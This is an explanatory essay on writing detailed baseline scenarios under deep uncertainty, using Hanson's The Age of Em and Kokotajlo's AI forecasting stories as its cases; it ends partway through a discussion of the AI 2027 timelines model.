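# Presenting a detailed baseline scenario under deep uncertainty

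## What a baseline scenario is and what the dispute is about

A baseline scenario describes one possible future that people use as a reference, describing other possible futures as changes to it. Budget offices write baselines to measure the effect of new laws, and futurists write them as a starting point for planning. A few authors have applied the method to futures so unfamiliar that nobody can give them trustworthy probabilities. They state a few premises and work out hundreds of specific claims about life in that future, including details such as wages and cooling pipes. The economist Robin Hanson did this in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of computer-emulated human brains. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, has done something similar in stories that assign dates to developments in AI. People disagree about whether so much detail about such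 an uncertain subject helps anyone, and they often use the same few words to mean different things.

The word "scenario" has no single agreed definition. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) reviewed the techniques that futurists use and found more than two dozen definitions of the word.

Suppose Anna is giving a garden party for eighty guests. "There is a 40 percent chance of rain" is a *forecast*, a claim about what will happen, with or without a number. If Anna imagines one particular afternoon, in which the guests arrive at two, the sky stays clear and the food lasts until six, she has a *scenario*, a description of one possible future, whether or not she thinks it likely. "If it rains, everyone will crowd into the living room, which holds thirty" is a *conditional prediction*. It depends on a *premise*, here the rain, which Anna takes as given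 while she works out what follows. Her prediction may be right even if it doesn't rain, but it would then go untested.

Anna cannot write a full plan for every kind of weather and every number of guests. So she plans the dry afternoon with eighty guests, hour by hour, and treats the rest as changes to it, such as rain at four or twenty more people. The dry afternoon is her *baseline scenario*, and each changed version is a *variation*. A variation takes some work because changing one premise changes other things too. Rain, for example, sends the guests indoors and puts out the grill.

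### Deep uncertainty

Anna can look up the chance of rain because meteorologists have long records of days like hers. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for such cases, where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know this, generally because the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to assemble the group. People still produce odds in these cases, but without a record to base them on. Knight observed that someone facing a single decision will express an opinion as odds, and then feel about that number much as they would about any other probability.

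*Deep uncertainty* is a later and broader idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) used the term in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. They applied it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into that model, or how to value the outcomes. Disagreements over values matter most when people have to choose a policy. For someone who only wants to describe the future, the difficulty is in choosing the model and the probabilities.

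Deep uncertainty differs from having wide error bars. An error bar is a range with a probability attached, such as "between 9 and 12 billion people in 2100, with 90 percent confidence". Drawing even a wide one requires settling on a model and a probability distribution. Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows how wide the range should be, and the model may leave out the factor that turns out to matter most. For example, in World3, the computer model behind the *Limits to Growth* study of the 1970s, growth ran into resource shortages and society collapsed. Economists objected, as Lempert and colleagues recount, that the model had no prices in it. In a real market, a scarce material becomes expensive, and people use less of it or find a substitute. Wider ranges for the stocks of ore would not have added that mechanism to the model. Critics added that a modeller in 1900 with the same equations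 would have predicted a similar catastrophe for the twentieth century, since nobody then could have foreseen the Green Revolution, the large rise in crop yields after the Second World War.

Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel set out a scale that runs from complete certainty to total ignorance, with five levels in between. They cite an older analyst, Quade, who ranked random variation among the least of an analyst's worries. Ignorance about the state of the world and about human behaviour matters far more, and nobody has a probability distribution for either.

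Lempert and colleagues think that asking experts for probabilities fails for the far future, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. In a political dispute like the one over climate policy, each party can also pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted. Lempert and colleagues propose testing policies against a great many scenarios at once, whereas Hanson and Kokotajlo each wrote out one future at length.

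### Three senses of "baseline"

Futurists usually use "baseline" to mean the most likely course of events. For Bishop and colleagues, it is the expected future, which analysts typically get by measuring present trends and extending them, and it is the basis for all the alternative scenarios. But with a thousand possible futures, even the most likely one may have only one chance in a hundred. Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who introduced scenarios to the study of the future, reportedly said, "The most likely future isn't." Bishop and colleagues accept this but still defend the expected future as the most plausible single scenario, because surprises will change some things and leave much unchanged.

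Budget offices use "baseline" to mean the course under unchanged policy. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, regularly publishes ten-year projections that assume current tax and spending laws generally stay in place. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, these projections "are not predictions"; they serve as a benchmark for measuring the effects of proposed laws. In its latest baseline, CBO (2026) projects a $1.9 trillion deficit for the year and a rise in federal debt from 101 percent of national output to 120 percent in 2036. The previous baseline, from January 2025, assumed the laws then in force, which Congress changed within months. CBO estimates that the 2025 reconciliation act, a large package of tax and spending changes, added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits over ten years and that higher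 tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion. The new laws did not refute the old baseline, which CBO needed to estimate their effects.

Hanson uses "baseline" in yet another way, for the case that is easiest to analyse. He wanted a simple scenario from which he and others could most easily work out variations, and he expected the actual future to be stranger than the one he described. Anna's dry afternoon can be a baseline of this kind. Even in a town where it rains on most Saturdays in May, it makes sense to write out the dry party first, because rain only adds complications.

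A reader who mistakes one kind of baseline for another will judge it by the wrong test. A likeliest-course baseline turns out to be a bad guess if trends break. A budget office's baseline isn't mistaken just because Congress later passes a law. An easiest-case baseline can be improbable from the start and still be useful, as long as its conditional predictions are sound and it can be adapted to the variations people care about.

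### The main cases

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* starts from a technology that science fiction writers and futurists have discussed for decades. An *em* is a working emulation of a particular human brain. Engineers scan the brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. Hanson assumes that ems become the first cheap machines able to do human work, at some point in the next century or so, and applies standard results from physics, engineering, economics, sociology and psychology to work out what sort of society would follow. In his scenario, billions of ems, perhaps trillions, live in a few hot, dense cities, where computer hardware fills about half the volume and pipes for cooling and transport fill the rest. Because owners can copy ems at will, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running one. The economy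 doubles every month or so, and ordinary humans live in retirement on their investments. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it experiences an era of two calendar years as about two thousand years. An em often splits off a copy to do a few hours' work and then end, and regards that ending much as a person today regards forgetting an afternoon. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that he was describing this world, not advocating it.

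Kokotajlo's first scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, has a different form, the *vignette*, which is a short, dated future history written forward from the present, one period at a time. He wrote it in 2021 for a workshop on such stories. He started with a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as though that history had happened, and so on. He argued that most storytellers fix the ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to reach an ending. In his 2022, chatbots are entertaining but erratic. In 2023 excitement about AI becomes extreme, and in 2024 it fades while China and the United States fight over computer chips. By 2025 AIs play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. In 2026 AI assistants finally do useful economic work, while propaganda written with AI splits the internet into hostile territories. Kokotajlo admitted that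 he had to make things up to reach that level of detail. He had meant to continue the story to its end, whether utopia, extinction or something else, but published only as far as 2026.

Four years later he finished the work with four co-authors. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave their best guess at how AI would come to surpass people, aiming for predictive accuracy. The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that order burritos and bungle tasks. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AIs speed up its research on better training methods by half in early 2026. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model, and during that year the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at every task. Kokotajlo and his colleagues warned that their forecasts were much less certain after 2026, and thought this last advance might plausibly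 happen up to five times slower or faster. They wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. So far events have moved in the predicted direction but more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the pace in the story, and later at about 75 percent.

Of the three kinds of baseline, *AI 2027* is closest to the one that describes the most likely course of events. But a detailed scenario does not have to predict the most likely course. *AI 2040*, the next long scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), is explicitly presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

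Hanson's premise is that the first machines to replace human workers are copies of human brains, whereas in *AI 2027* they are neural networks that companies train on text and practice tasks. At most one of these scenarios can be right as a forecast, but both could be sound as sets of conditional predictions.

### The defence and the objection

Neither Kokotajlo nor Hanson expects the future to match his scenario. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and Hanson acknowledged that he might have misapplied some of the science. The dispute is about how a detailed scenario can be useful when everyone agrees that parts of it will be wrong.

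Defenders argue that detail lets other people correct the author. An engineer can check whether half a city's volume is a sensible allowance for pipes, but not whether future cities will be "very different". Hanson told MIT IDE that he hoped experts in each field would read the book and judge publicly whether he had applied their field's basic results reasonably. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, invited readers to argue against their scenario, and planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. The author may also learn from writing in detail. Kokotajlo found that having to keep asking what would really happen next made it painfully clear how little he knew.

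Defenders also argue that a detailed scenario saves work. Instead of imagining a whole society from scratch, someone who thinks that ems would run slowly, or that governments would forbid copying them, can change that premise in Hanson's scenario and trace which of his conclusions change, much as the CBO measures a bill against its baseline.

Critics answer that errors compound. Bishop and colleagues explain that in a branching tree of events, the probability of reaching the end of a path is the product of the probabilities at each branch along it. If a path has three branches, each with an 80% probability, the whole path has a probability of about 51%. A scenario with hundreds of claims is a *conjunction*, a statement that all of them are true, so it can't be more probable than its least probable claim. A mistaken claim also undermines any claims inferred from it. For example, if em wages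 do not fall to the cost of running an em, whatever Hanson inferred from low wages loses its support.

Critics also worry that a single vivid scenario, with names and dates, may convince readers more than it should and lead them to overlook other futures. Lempert and colleagues hold that any single story about the long-term future is bound to be wrong, and they compare a lone scenario to a one-legged stool. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) warns that experts who bring predictions to policy debates under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, stated the general doubt as strongly as any critic in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that there are too many possibilities for anyone to predict the path events will take. He then argued that Kokotajlo's 2021 story had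 nevertheless turned out largely right.

A date in a scenario's title can be enough to mislead readers. In November 2025, seven months after publishing AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to its web page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know when anyone would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. When they wrote the scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year in their estimates, but their median, the year by which they gave even odds, was somewhat later.

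## How the premises are chosen and the predictions derived

In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains why he would rather start from an easy case than a likely one. The post is partly a defence of scenario planning, in which people write a handful of contrasting stories about the future that together span the main disagreements. Hanson concedes that people trained in the hard sciences roll their eyes at this, and that insiders can usually get whatever answer they want from it. But he finds himself doing something very similar when he tries to think hard about the future.

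### Starting from an easy case

One advantage of choosing the most probable scenario as a baseline is that variations on it may have similar probabilities to one another. Hanson thinks it is often more useful to choose a simple scenario, meaning one where people can easily work out the consequences of the scenario and of small changes to it.

His example is war. Even if a major war in the next century is more likely than not, a forecaster might do well to start from a century without one. It is then fairly easy to add a war between India and Pakistan, or one between China and Taiwan, and ask what changes. If the baseline already contained the India-Pakistan war, anyone who wanted to study only a war over Taiwan would first have to remove the first war and the refugees, ruined cities and new alliances it caused.

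Simplicity can't be the only test, though. A scenario in which an asteroid kills everything on Earth is extremely simple, because it leaves no economy to predict. Hanson therefore includes some features because they are central to the question, some because they seem far likelier than the alternatives, and some because they make the scenario and its variations easier to analyse. He includes the century without a war for the last of these reasons.

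Economists often start by assuming that a market is competitive, even when they doubt it is, because they can then calculate what happens when supply or demand shifts. They can add a monopoly or a price control later, though this makes the calculation harder.

In an old joke, a drunk searches for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there, though he dropped them somewhere else. Hanson admits the keys probably aren't under the lamppost, but he defends starting there because the lit area is a good place to anchor a mental map before searching in the dark.

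Commenters under the post were not persuaded. They suspected that the future is *fat-tailed*, meaning that rare, extreme outcomes are likely enough and large enough to account for much of what matters. An insurance company can often avoid such risks by refusing to cover them, but someone thinking about the next century can't. They objected to working through a short, incomplete list of alternatives, because the event that matters most may be a "black swan" that nobody listed. They did not object to idealised cases, which every science uses.

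This objection applies most to someone who writes four or five scenarios and treats them as the full range. Hanson wrote one and didn't claim that it covered the others. But the objection also shows a limit of a baseline scenario, which is that it helps people only with the variations they think to try. People given a baseline of a peaceful century will think of adding a war, but even a well-chosen baseline gives little warning of changes that have never occurred to them.

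### The premises of *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson applies standard results from many fields to a world in which ems are cheap to make. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said he went through the fields one at a time, took the easy predictions from each, and moved on whenever a question became complicated. He tried not to be creative about anything except the question itself.

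His question centers on cheap ems. He also has to assume that ems arrive before any other kind of AI can do all human work, or employers would have little use for them. He thought this likely because he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, going all the way to human level would take two to four centuries, and he expected ems within about one.

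This premise has aged worse than any other in the book. Binder (2026) observed in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that by August 2026, AI systems were producing original proofs for long-open mathematical problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

Hanson listed his simplifying premises in an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. One is to describe the em era after everyone has got used to it and leave out the transition. During a transition, people are anxious and don't know where they are going, so their behaviour is hard to predict. People today have had time to get used to industrial life, and he wants to study ems at the same stage.

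Hanson also assumes that markets are competitive, with many buyers and sellers for everything and little regulation. This lets him use supply and demand, the economist's best tool. Nobody is in charge of such a world, so it can turn out in ways nobody likes, and Hanson presents his scenario as what would happen if people did the least to avoid it.

Hanson's prediction that copying drives wages down to the cost of running an em depends heavily on this premise. He estimates that about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, and about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring nearly all wages within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities. He acknowledges that a strong worldwide agreement to restrict copying could prevent this, but thinks it would require a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

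Hanson also assumes that ems are hard to modify. An owner can turn an em on or off, copy it, erase it, run it faster or slower, and make a limited set of tweaks, but cannot combine one person's musical ability with another person's memory of a Christmas holiday. This premise keeps ems human. If owners could redesign them freely, the research on how people work, quarrel and fall in love would soon stop applying to them, and Hanson would lose the evidence for most of his chapters on social life.

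The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), thought that Hanson couldn't use much of this evidence anyway. Hanson often argues that ems will do what people do in a given situation because they are copies of people. But he also holds that nearly all ems descend from a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, he argued, most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of what happened.

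Hanson allows for some selection. His typical em is about as exceptional as an Olympic gold medallist and may work twelve hours of each day it experiences. Still, Caplan's point applies to any prediction Hanson takes from average human behaviour. Someone has to check whether employers' choice of whom to copy would reverse that prediction.

Finally, when people do something today and nobody fully understands why, Hanson assumes that they will keep doing it. For example, there are several theories about why people swear, but he doesn't need to choose between them to predict that ems will probably swear too. This rule lets him fill in many details that he has no theory for.

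According to the official site of *The Age of Em*, Hanson chose the values in his scenario either because they were the most likely or because they were simple enough to support further analysis. A reader therefore can't assume that Hanson believes any given premise. For some premises, he gives both kinds of reason. In his talk, he called the limits on editing ems a simplifying assumption, but in the book he also argues that they are realistic, because brains are complex and people will still understand them poorly when they first copy a brain.

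Some apparent premises are predictions. Fitch had listed the return of more conservative values among the book's starting points, and Hanson corrected him. In Hanson's view, religion and pressure to conform held people in farming societies to habits that did not come naturally. As people grew rich over the last few centuries, they became able to ignore this pressure and drifted back towards the looser attitudes of their hunter-gatherer ancestors. Ems earn barely enough to live on, so the pressure should work on them again.

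This prediction depends on low wages, which Hanson derives from his premises. It also depends on a theory of why values changed in the past, which he called questionable, though plausible enough. Many of the book's predictions also combine the shared premises with a theory or measurement borrowed from another field. Such a prediction can fail because the borrowed part is wrong, even if every premise holds.

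### From machine shops to a monthly doubling

The best-known number in the book is Hanson's estimate that the em economy doubles about once a month, which would make it grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Today's world economy doubles roughly every fifteen years.

Hanson's derivation starts from what limits growth now. Factories can make machines quickly, but a second machine is of little use to a worker already busy with the first. Since nobody can manufacture workers, most growth comes from making better machines, which is slow. Ems remove this limit because a factory that makes computer hardware is in effect making workers. Factories can then produce everything that production requires, so the economy can grow as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves.

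The next step is to find out how long manufacturing takes to reproduce itself. Hanson estimated that existing machine shops and factories need roughly one to three months to make machines equal in quantity, quality, variety and value to the ones they contain. He also considered 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times longer, in about five weeks. The self-replicating systems that engineers had sketched a few decades earlier would have taken six to twelve months to copy themselves. Hanson concluded that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months, and that further innovation would shorten this.

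Hanson then made a separate estimate from history. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years since industry began. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and about 67 times faster at the second. By these round numbers, if the next transition repeats one of those jumps, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to about three weeks or about twelve weeks, depending on which jump it repeats. Hanson's own range is one week to one month. He admits that this is a weak clue, and it rests on only two past transitions.

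From all of this, he chose a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book. It is a round number near the middle of a wide range, and he needed a definite value to calculate with.

The step from the machine shop to the whole economy is the weakest. A machine shop buys its steel, electricity and building from someone else. For the economy to double in a month, the steelworks, mines, power stations and construction firms must also double that fast. On Econlib, Caplan called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and said that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, from zoning rules to shortages of key natural resources. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that Caplan seemed to accept that standard growth models can predict far faster growth once factories can make substitutes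 for workers.

Binder has since calculated how fast physical output could grow if the whole supply chain had to grow together. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others, and data on the equipment each industry owns. He then applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder's workers are robots run by AI rather than ems, but the calculation requires only that factories can make them. He found that physical output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods.

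The details are in his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If labour cost nothing and factories ran as they do now, the doubling time would be 1.1 years. Paying for robots and computers raises it only to 1.2 years, so it depends mostly on how long it takes to make ordinary machines and buildings. Running every plant around the clock would shorten the doubling time, while poorer ores, construction delays and people's wish to consume some of the output would lengthen it. It stays between about six months and three years under most of the combinations he tried.

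Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reached a similar figure by cruder methods in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Its first method uses the value of the equipment and buildings in US manufacturing, which is about twice the value that the sector adds in a year. This suggests a doubling time of about two years. Better management and work through the night would bring it down to a year or less. A second method, based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself, also gives about a year.

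These estimates support Hanson's claim that growth would become far faster than ever before, and count against Caplan's expectation that ems would not even double the present growth rate. But they don't support Hanson's figure of one month, at least with today's methods. In a later part of the series, Binder estimates four to eight months if manufacturers redesigned their methods to suit cheap labour and a very high return on capital, using shorter-lived equipment and dropping the offices that exist only for human staff.

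An engineer who commented on that part had estimated that a machine shop with human staff, the kind of business Hanson started from, would need about a year to duplicate itself. He could cut this to about five weeks, mainly by making everything five times smaller, since most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. Shrinking everything may suit Hanson's scenario better than Binder's. A robotic body only a millimetre or two tall would suit an em that runs at a thousand times human speed, so many of the workers might be tiny already. But the one-month figure then depends on building a miniature economy, which is a much bigger assumption than one would expect from a quick look at existing workshops.

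Hanson's decision to skip the transition also matters here, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools that such growth would require. In Binder's model of the build-up, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two years to double again, and the economy approaches its top speed only later.

### From tired brains to hour-long jobs

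Hanson's prediction about the length of em jobs is much more modest, and he starts from measurements of human workers. Mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent for each minute of rest. A person therefore needs about one minute of rest for every ten minutes of work, so breaks should take up roughly a tenth of the working day. Hanson adds that people shouldn't go much more than an hour or two between breaks.

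Ems get tired because they are copies of human brains and nobody knows how to edit the tiredness out. Instead of letting an em rest, an employer can make a *spur*, a copy that starts out fresh, does one job, and then ends or retires. A spur needs no sleep or leisure, and Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts the cost of labour by a factor of two or three. He concludes that employers will divide a lot of work into jobs of about an hour, and that many spurs will last about that long. This is an hour as the spur experiences it, which at a thousand times human speed takes 3.6 seconds.

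The weak point is the last step, which derives the hour from the two rates. The rates determine how much of the day goes to rest, but not how long each stretch of work should be. Ten minutes of work followed by one of rest fits them as well as a hundred minutes followed by ten. If tiredness were all that mattered, employers would want to run each spur for as short a time as possible, since it does its best work in its first minute.

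What stops them is the cost of getting started. Someone has to explain the job to the spur and collect the results. Suppose this takes *s* minutes, and the spur then works for *T* minutes. Because it slows down by 0.1 percent a minute, it does only *T* − 0.0005*T*² minutes' worth of fresh work, while the employer pays for *T* + *s* minutes. The employer gets the most work per paid minute when

*T* = √(*s*² + 2000*s*) − *s*.

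If it takes two minutes to get started, the best length is about an hour, as Hanson predicts. At ten minutes the best length is over two hours, and at thirty seconds it is about half an hour. The start-up time matters as much as tiredness, and we can't determine it from studies of human workers, because a person coming back from a coffee break already knows what the job is.

The rate of tiring may not be fixed either. *Mental fatigue has psychological triggers* (Robison, 2025) explains that psychologists have argued for over a century about why mental work tires people. Some think that mental effort drains a limited supply of energy, as exercise tires a muscle. Others think that the mind wanders when the work isn't rewarding enough compared with the alternatives. If the second group is right, Hanson's ems, workaholics who love their jobs, might tire much more slowly than the people in the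 studies. If getting started takes two minutes, halving the rate of tiring would increase the best length from an hour to nearly an hour and a half.

An error of that size would do little harm. If spurs turn out to last three hours, most of what Hanson wrote about them still applies.

### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time. He conditioned each year on the ones he had already written, treating them as true while he worked out the next.

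Kokotajlo kept a version of the story if he knew of no other that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible. A version could meet this standard and still be unlikely, just as the favourite in a race with twenty horses may have only one chance in eight of winning. At several points, he thought his next step seemed implausible, but he couldn't think of a better one and moved on.

The story's AI assistants show how one year leads to the next. In 2022, programmers begin to combine many uses of a language model into larger programs, which Kokotajlo calls bureaucracies, but these are not yet very useful. By 2024 some of the products from the year before have started to work, but the AIs still get distracted when they write long notes to themselves. In 2025 developers train a whole bureaucracy by trial and error until it can play Diplomacy as well as human experts. The assistants that do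 useful economic work in 2026 use the technology developed for the game. If the Diplomacy project had failed, Kokotajlo would have needed another way to get to the assistants.

His account of propaganda develops in a similar way. In 2024, political campaigns use AI models to persuade voters. The methods improve, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories with different censors. By then, those territories have shaped Western politicians, and their governments can hardly get anything done.

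Some of his claims do not depend on what happens the year before. He estimated the cost of training a large model by adjusting a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that costs would fall about 50 percent faster than she expected in the near term. In his scenario for 2025, training that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million. This estimate comes from a trend, so it does not depend on other developments, such as whether anyone has taught an AI to play Diplomacy.

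Hanson leaves out the transition because people in the middle of one are hard to predict. Kokotajlo's year-by-year story about the arrival of powerful AI is almost entirely about the transition. He wanted to know in what order things might happen and how long they would take, so Hanson's approach would have been of little use to him.

### Shared premises and chains

Anna's plan for her garden party includes both kinds of prediction. From her premise of eighty guests, she works out how many glasses to borrow, how much ice to buy and how many cars will need parking. She does each calculation separately, so a mistake about the cars doesn't affect the number of glasses. In her timetable, each event depends on the one before it. The guests arrive at two, she lights the grill at three, the food is ready at four and the speeches start at five. If the guests arrive an hour late, everything after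 that is late as well.

*The Age of Em* is mostly like the glasses, the ice and the cars. In the first chapter, Hanson invites readers to skip to whichever sections interest them, because sections rarely depend much on earlier ones. The Bayesian Investor blog's review, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), compares the book to a reference work and notes that most of its chapters can be read in any order. If Hanson has misjudged how much space a city needs for cooling pipes, his prediction that ems will swear is no less likely to be right. But nearly all of the predictions share the same few premises, so if employers never get cheap ems, hundreds of predictions will go untested.

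Hanson predicts what will probably happen if his premises hold, and he keeps the same premises from the first chapter to the last. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo mostly builds each year's predictions on those for earlier years. His 2023 assumes his 2022, and his 2026 assumes everything he wrote about the four years before it. An early mistake can therefore spoil much of what comes later, and the chance that every step is right shrinks as the story goes on.

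Hanson said "rarely", which allows exceptions, and the monthly doubling is one. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he explains that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that what they learned in training would stay useful until they retired. To live a hundred years in one month, an em has to run about 1,200 times faster than a human, which is close to the speed Hanson gives for a typical em.

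That speed determines how far apart ems can be when they meet in virtual reality. If a human takes about a tenth of a second to react, an em running a thousand times faster takes a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can make the round trip without a noticeable delay only if the ems are within 15 kilometres of each other. Hanson gives the same distance and uses it to argue that ems will crowd into a few dense cities. If the economy doubled once a year, as Binder calculates, a century-long career would require only a hundred times human speed, and ems could meet from 150 kilometres apart.

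## How specific claims invite correction

In the 2024 section of *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that most of America gets its news from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, told him that this was probably an exaggeration, because many Americans are over forty and get their news from television, radio or print, and many of those who read it online go straight to news sites. Kokotajlo added her point in a marked edit. He still expected social media and news aggregators to matter more by 2024, but he no longer knew whether their share would pass 50 percent.

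The word "most" committed Kokotajlo to more than half, so Grace could see where they disagreed and which evidence mattered, and he then had to defend the claim or change it. If he had written only that social media would have a growing influence on what people believe, her facts about television would not have counted against the claim. It would be true whether the share of Americans who get their news from social media rose from 20 percent to 21 or to 90. He and Grace could have held very different views of 2024 without either of them noticing.

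The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general account of this in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). In his sense, a statement has more content the more possibilities it rules out. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" has more content than "It will rain on Friday", because a wet Saturday would refute the first statement but not the second. It is also less probable. If Ct is the content of a statement, *p* is its probability, and *ab* is the statement that *a* and *b* are both true, then

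Ct(*ab*) ≥ Ct(*a*), while *p*(*ab*) ≤ *p*(*a*).

Anyone who says more must accept a lower chance of being right about all of it. Popper thought scientists should accept this, because a claim that rules out a lot is easier to refute, and people learn by finding out they were wrong. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the same trade-off on Daniel Filan's podcast (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are still worth working out, even when each one is unlikely.

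Popper had in mind claims that someone can test, but most claims in a scenario are about years that haven't arrived. Until then, critics can only check what the author used to reach the claims, such as facts about the present, borrowed measurements and arithmetic. Grace, for example, had no data from 2024, but she knew where Americans had been getting their news a few years before Kokotajlo wrote. So critics can correct a specific claim early only if it also comes with some reasoning. "In 2031 there will be 1,204 robot taxis in Lima" is extremely specific, but until 2031 critics can say little about it unless the author explains where the number came from.

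### Stories and edits

Kokotajlo wrote his story for a two-day online workshop that he and Grace organised in June 2021. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, planned for people to write plausible future histories, read each other's, criticise the implausible parts, amend their own and repeat. He gave two examples of the criticism he wanted: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and, for a story in which twenty nations promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI, the question of why and how they would do so. Participants did not need realistic views about the future, since the idea was to write down whatever they had and improve it. People who didn't want to write could come just to criticise.

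A story can invite correction without numbers, but numbers help. Under the announcement, Donald Hobson posted a short vignette in which AI learns to produce irresistible ideologies. Believers take over the universities, neighbours fight small civil wars, and technology then stagnates for many years. The events come in a clear order, so a reader can question whether the wars would follow, but nobody can object that they come too soon because Hobson gave no dates.

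The day after posting the story, Kokotajlo also edited his description of chatbots in 2022, adding that he had learned of a Chinese chatbot market already worth $420 million a year, with 10 million active users. According to one article, the world market was worth about $2 billion in 2021 and would grow by around 30 percent a year. Kokotajlo predicted faster growth. At 30 percent a year, the market would reach about $7.4 billion by 2026, so his edit added a figure that later readers could check.

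Both edits concerned facts about the present, and neither changed the plot. Propaganda still splits the internet by 2026, although Kokotajlo had argued for its influence partly on the grounds that most Americans got their news where it circulated. To follow through on Grace's correction, he would have had to ask how much the propaganda could achieve if many older voters were watching television instead.

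### Corrections without a critic

Writing specific claims can also lead authors to correct themselves. Kokotajlo's first reason for writing his story was that a writer who works out a concrete example can find that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed.

In the happier published ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down, and a pause of a few months is enough to make the AIs safe, which takes some luck. Lifland and his co-authors had spent a while trying to write an ending that would still go well if making the AIs safe took much longer. Lifland told Filan that they couldn't find realistic geopolitical assumptions that would give people enough time. Someone who says only that countries could agree to slow down doesn't have to decide which government moves first, or what it gets in return.

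The authors also had to decide what goals their AIs would have. They didn't know, so they listed hypotheses, and the list became one of the research supplements on the scenario's website. They then chose one hypothesis for the story. Lifland remembered giving it a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

An author working alone can notice a missing step, but not a fact he has never heard of. Kokotajlo probably wouldn't have discovered the size of the Chinese chatbot market by asking himself what would happen next. Failing to write a plausible story is also only weak evidence that none exists. Fifteen months after *AI 2027*, several of its authors found a way to write a long delay in *AI 2040*. They did not have to think the delay likely, because the scenario was a recommendation, which Axios' *First look* (2026) called a "prescription".

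### The timelines model of *AI 2027*

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a very long critique of the model that *AI 2027* used to estimate when a company would build a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any programming task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, replied in detail about six months later in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

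The simpler version of the model starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of task that the AI completes at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. At an 80 percent success rate, the best AI in early 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes. The authors assumed that this horizon would first double in about 4.5 months, and gave a 45 percent probability that each later doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before.

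If the first doubling takes *t* months, and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before it, then *n* doublings take

*t*(1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ⁻¹) = *t*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*) months.

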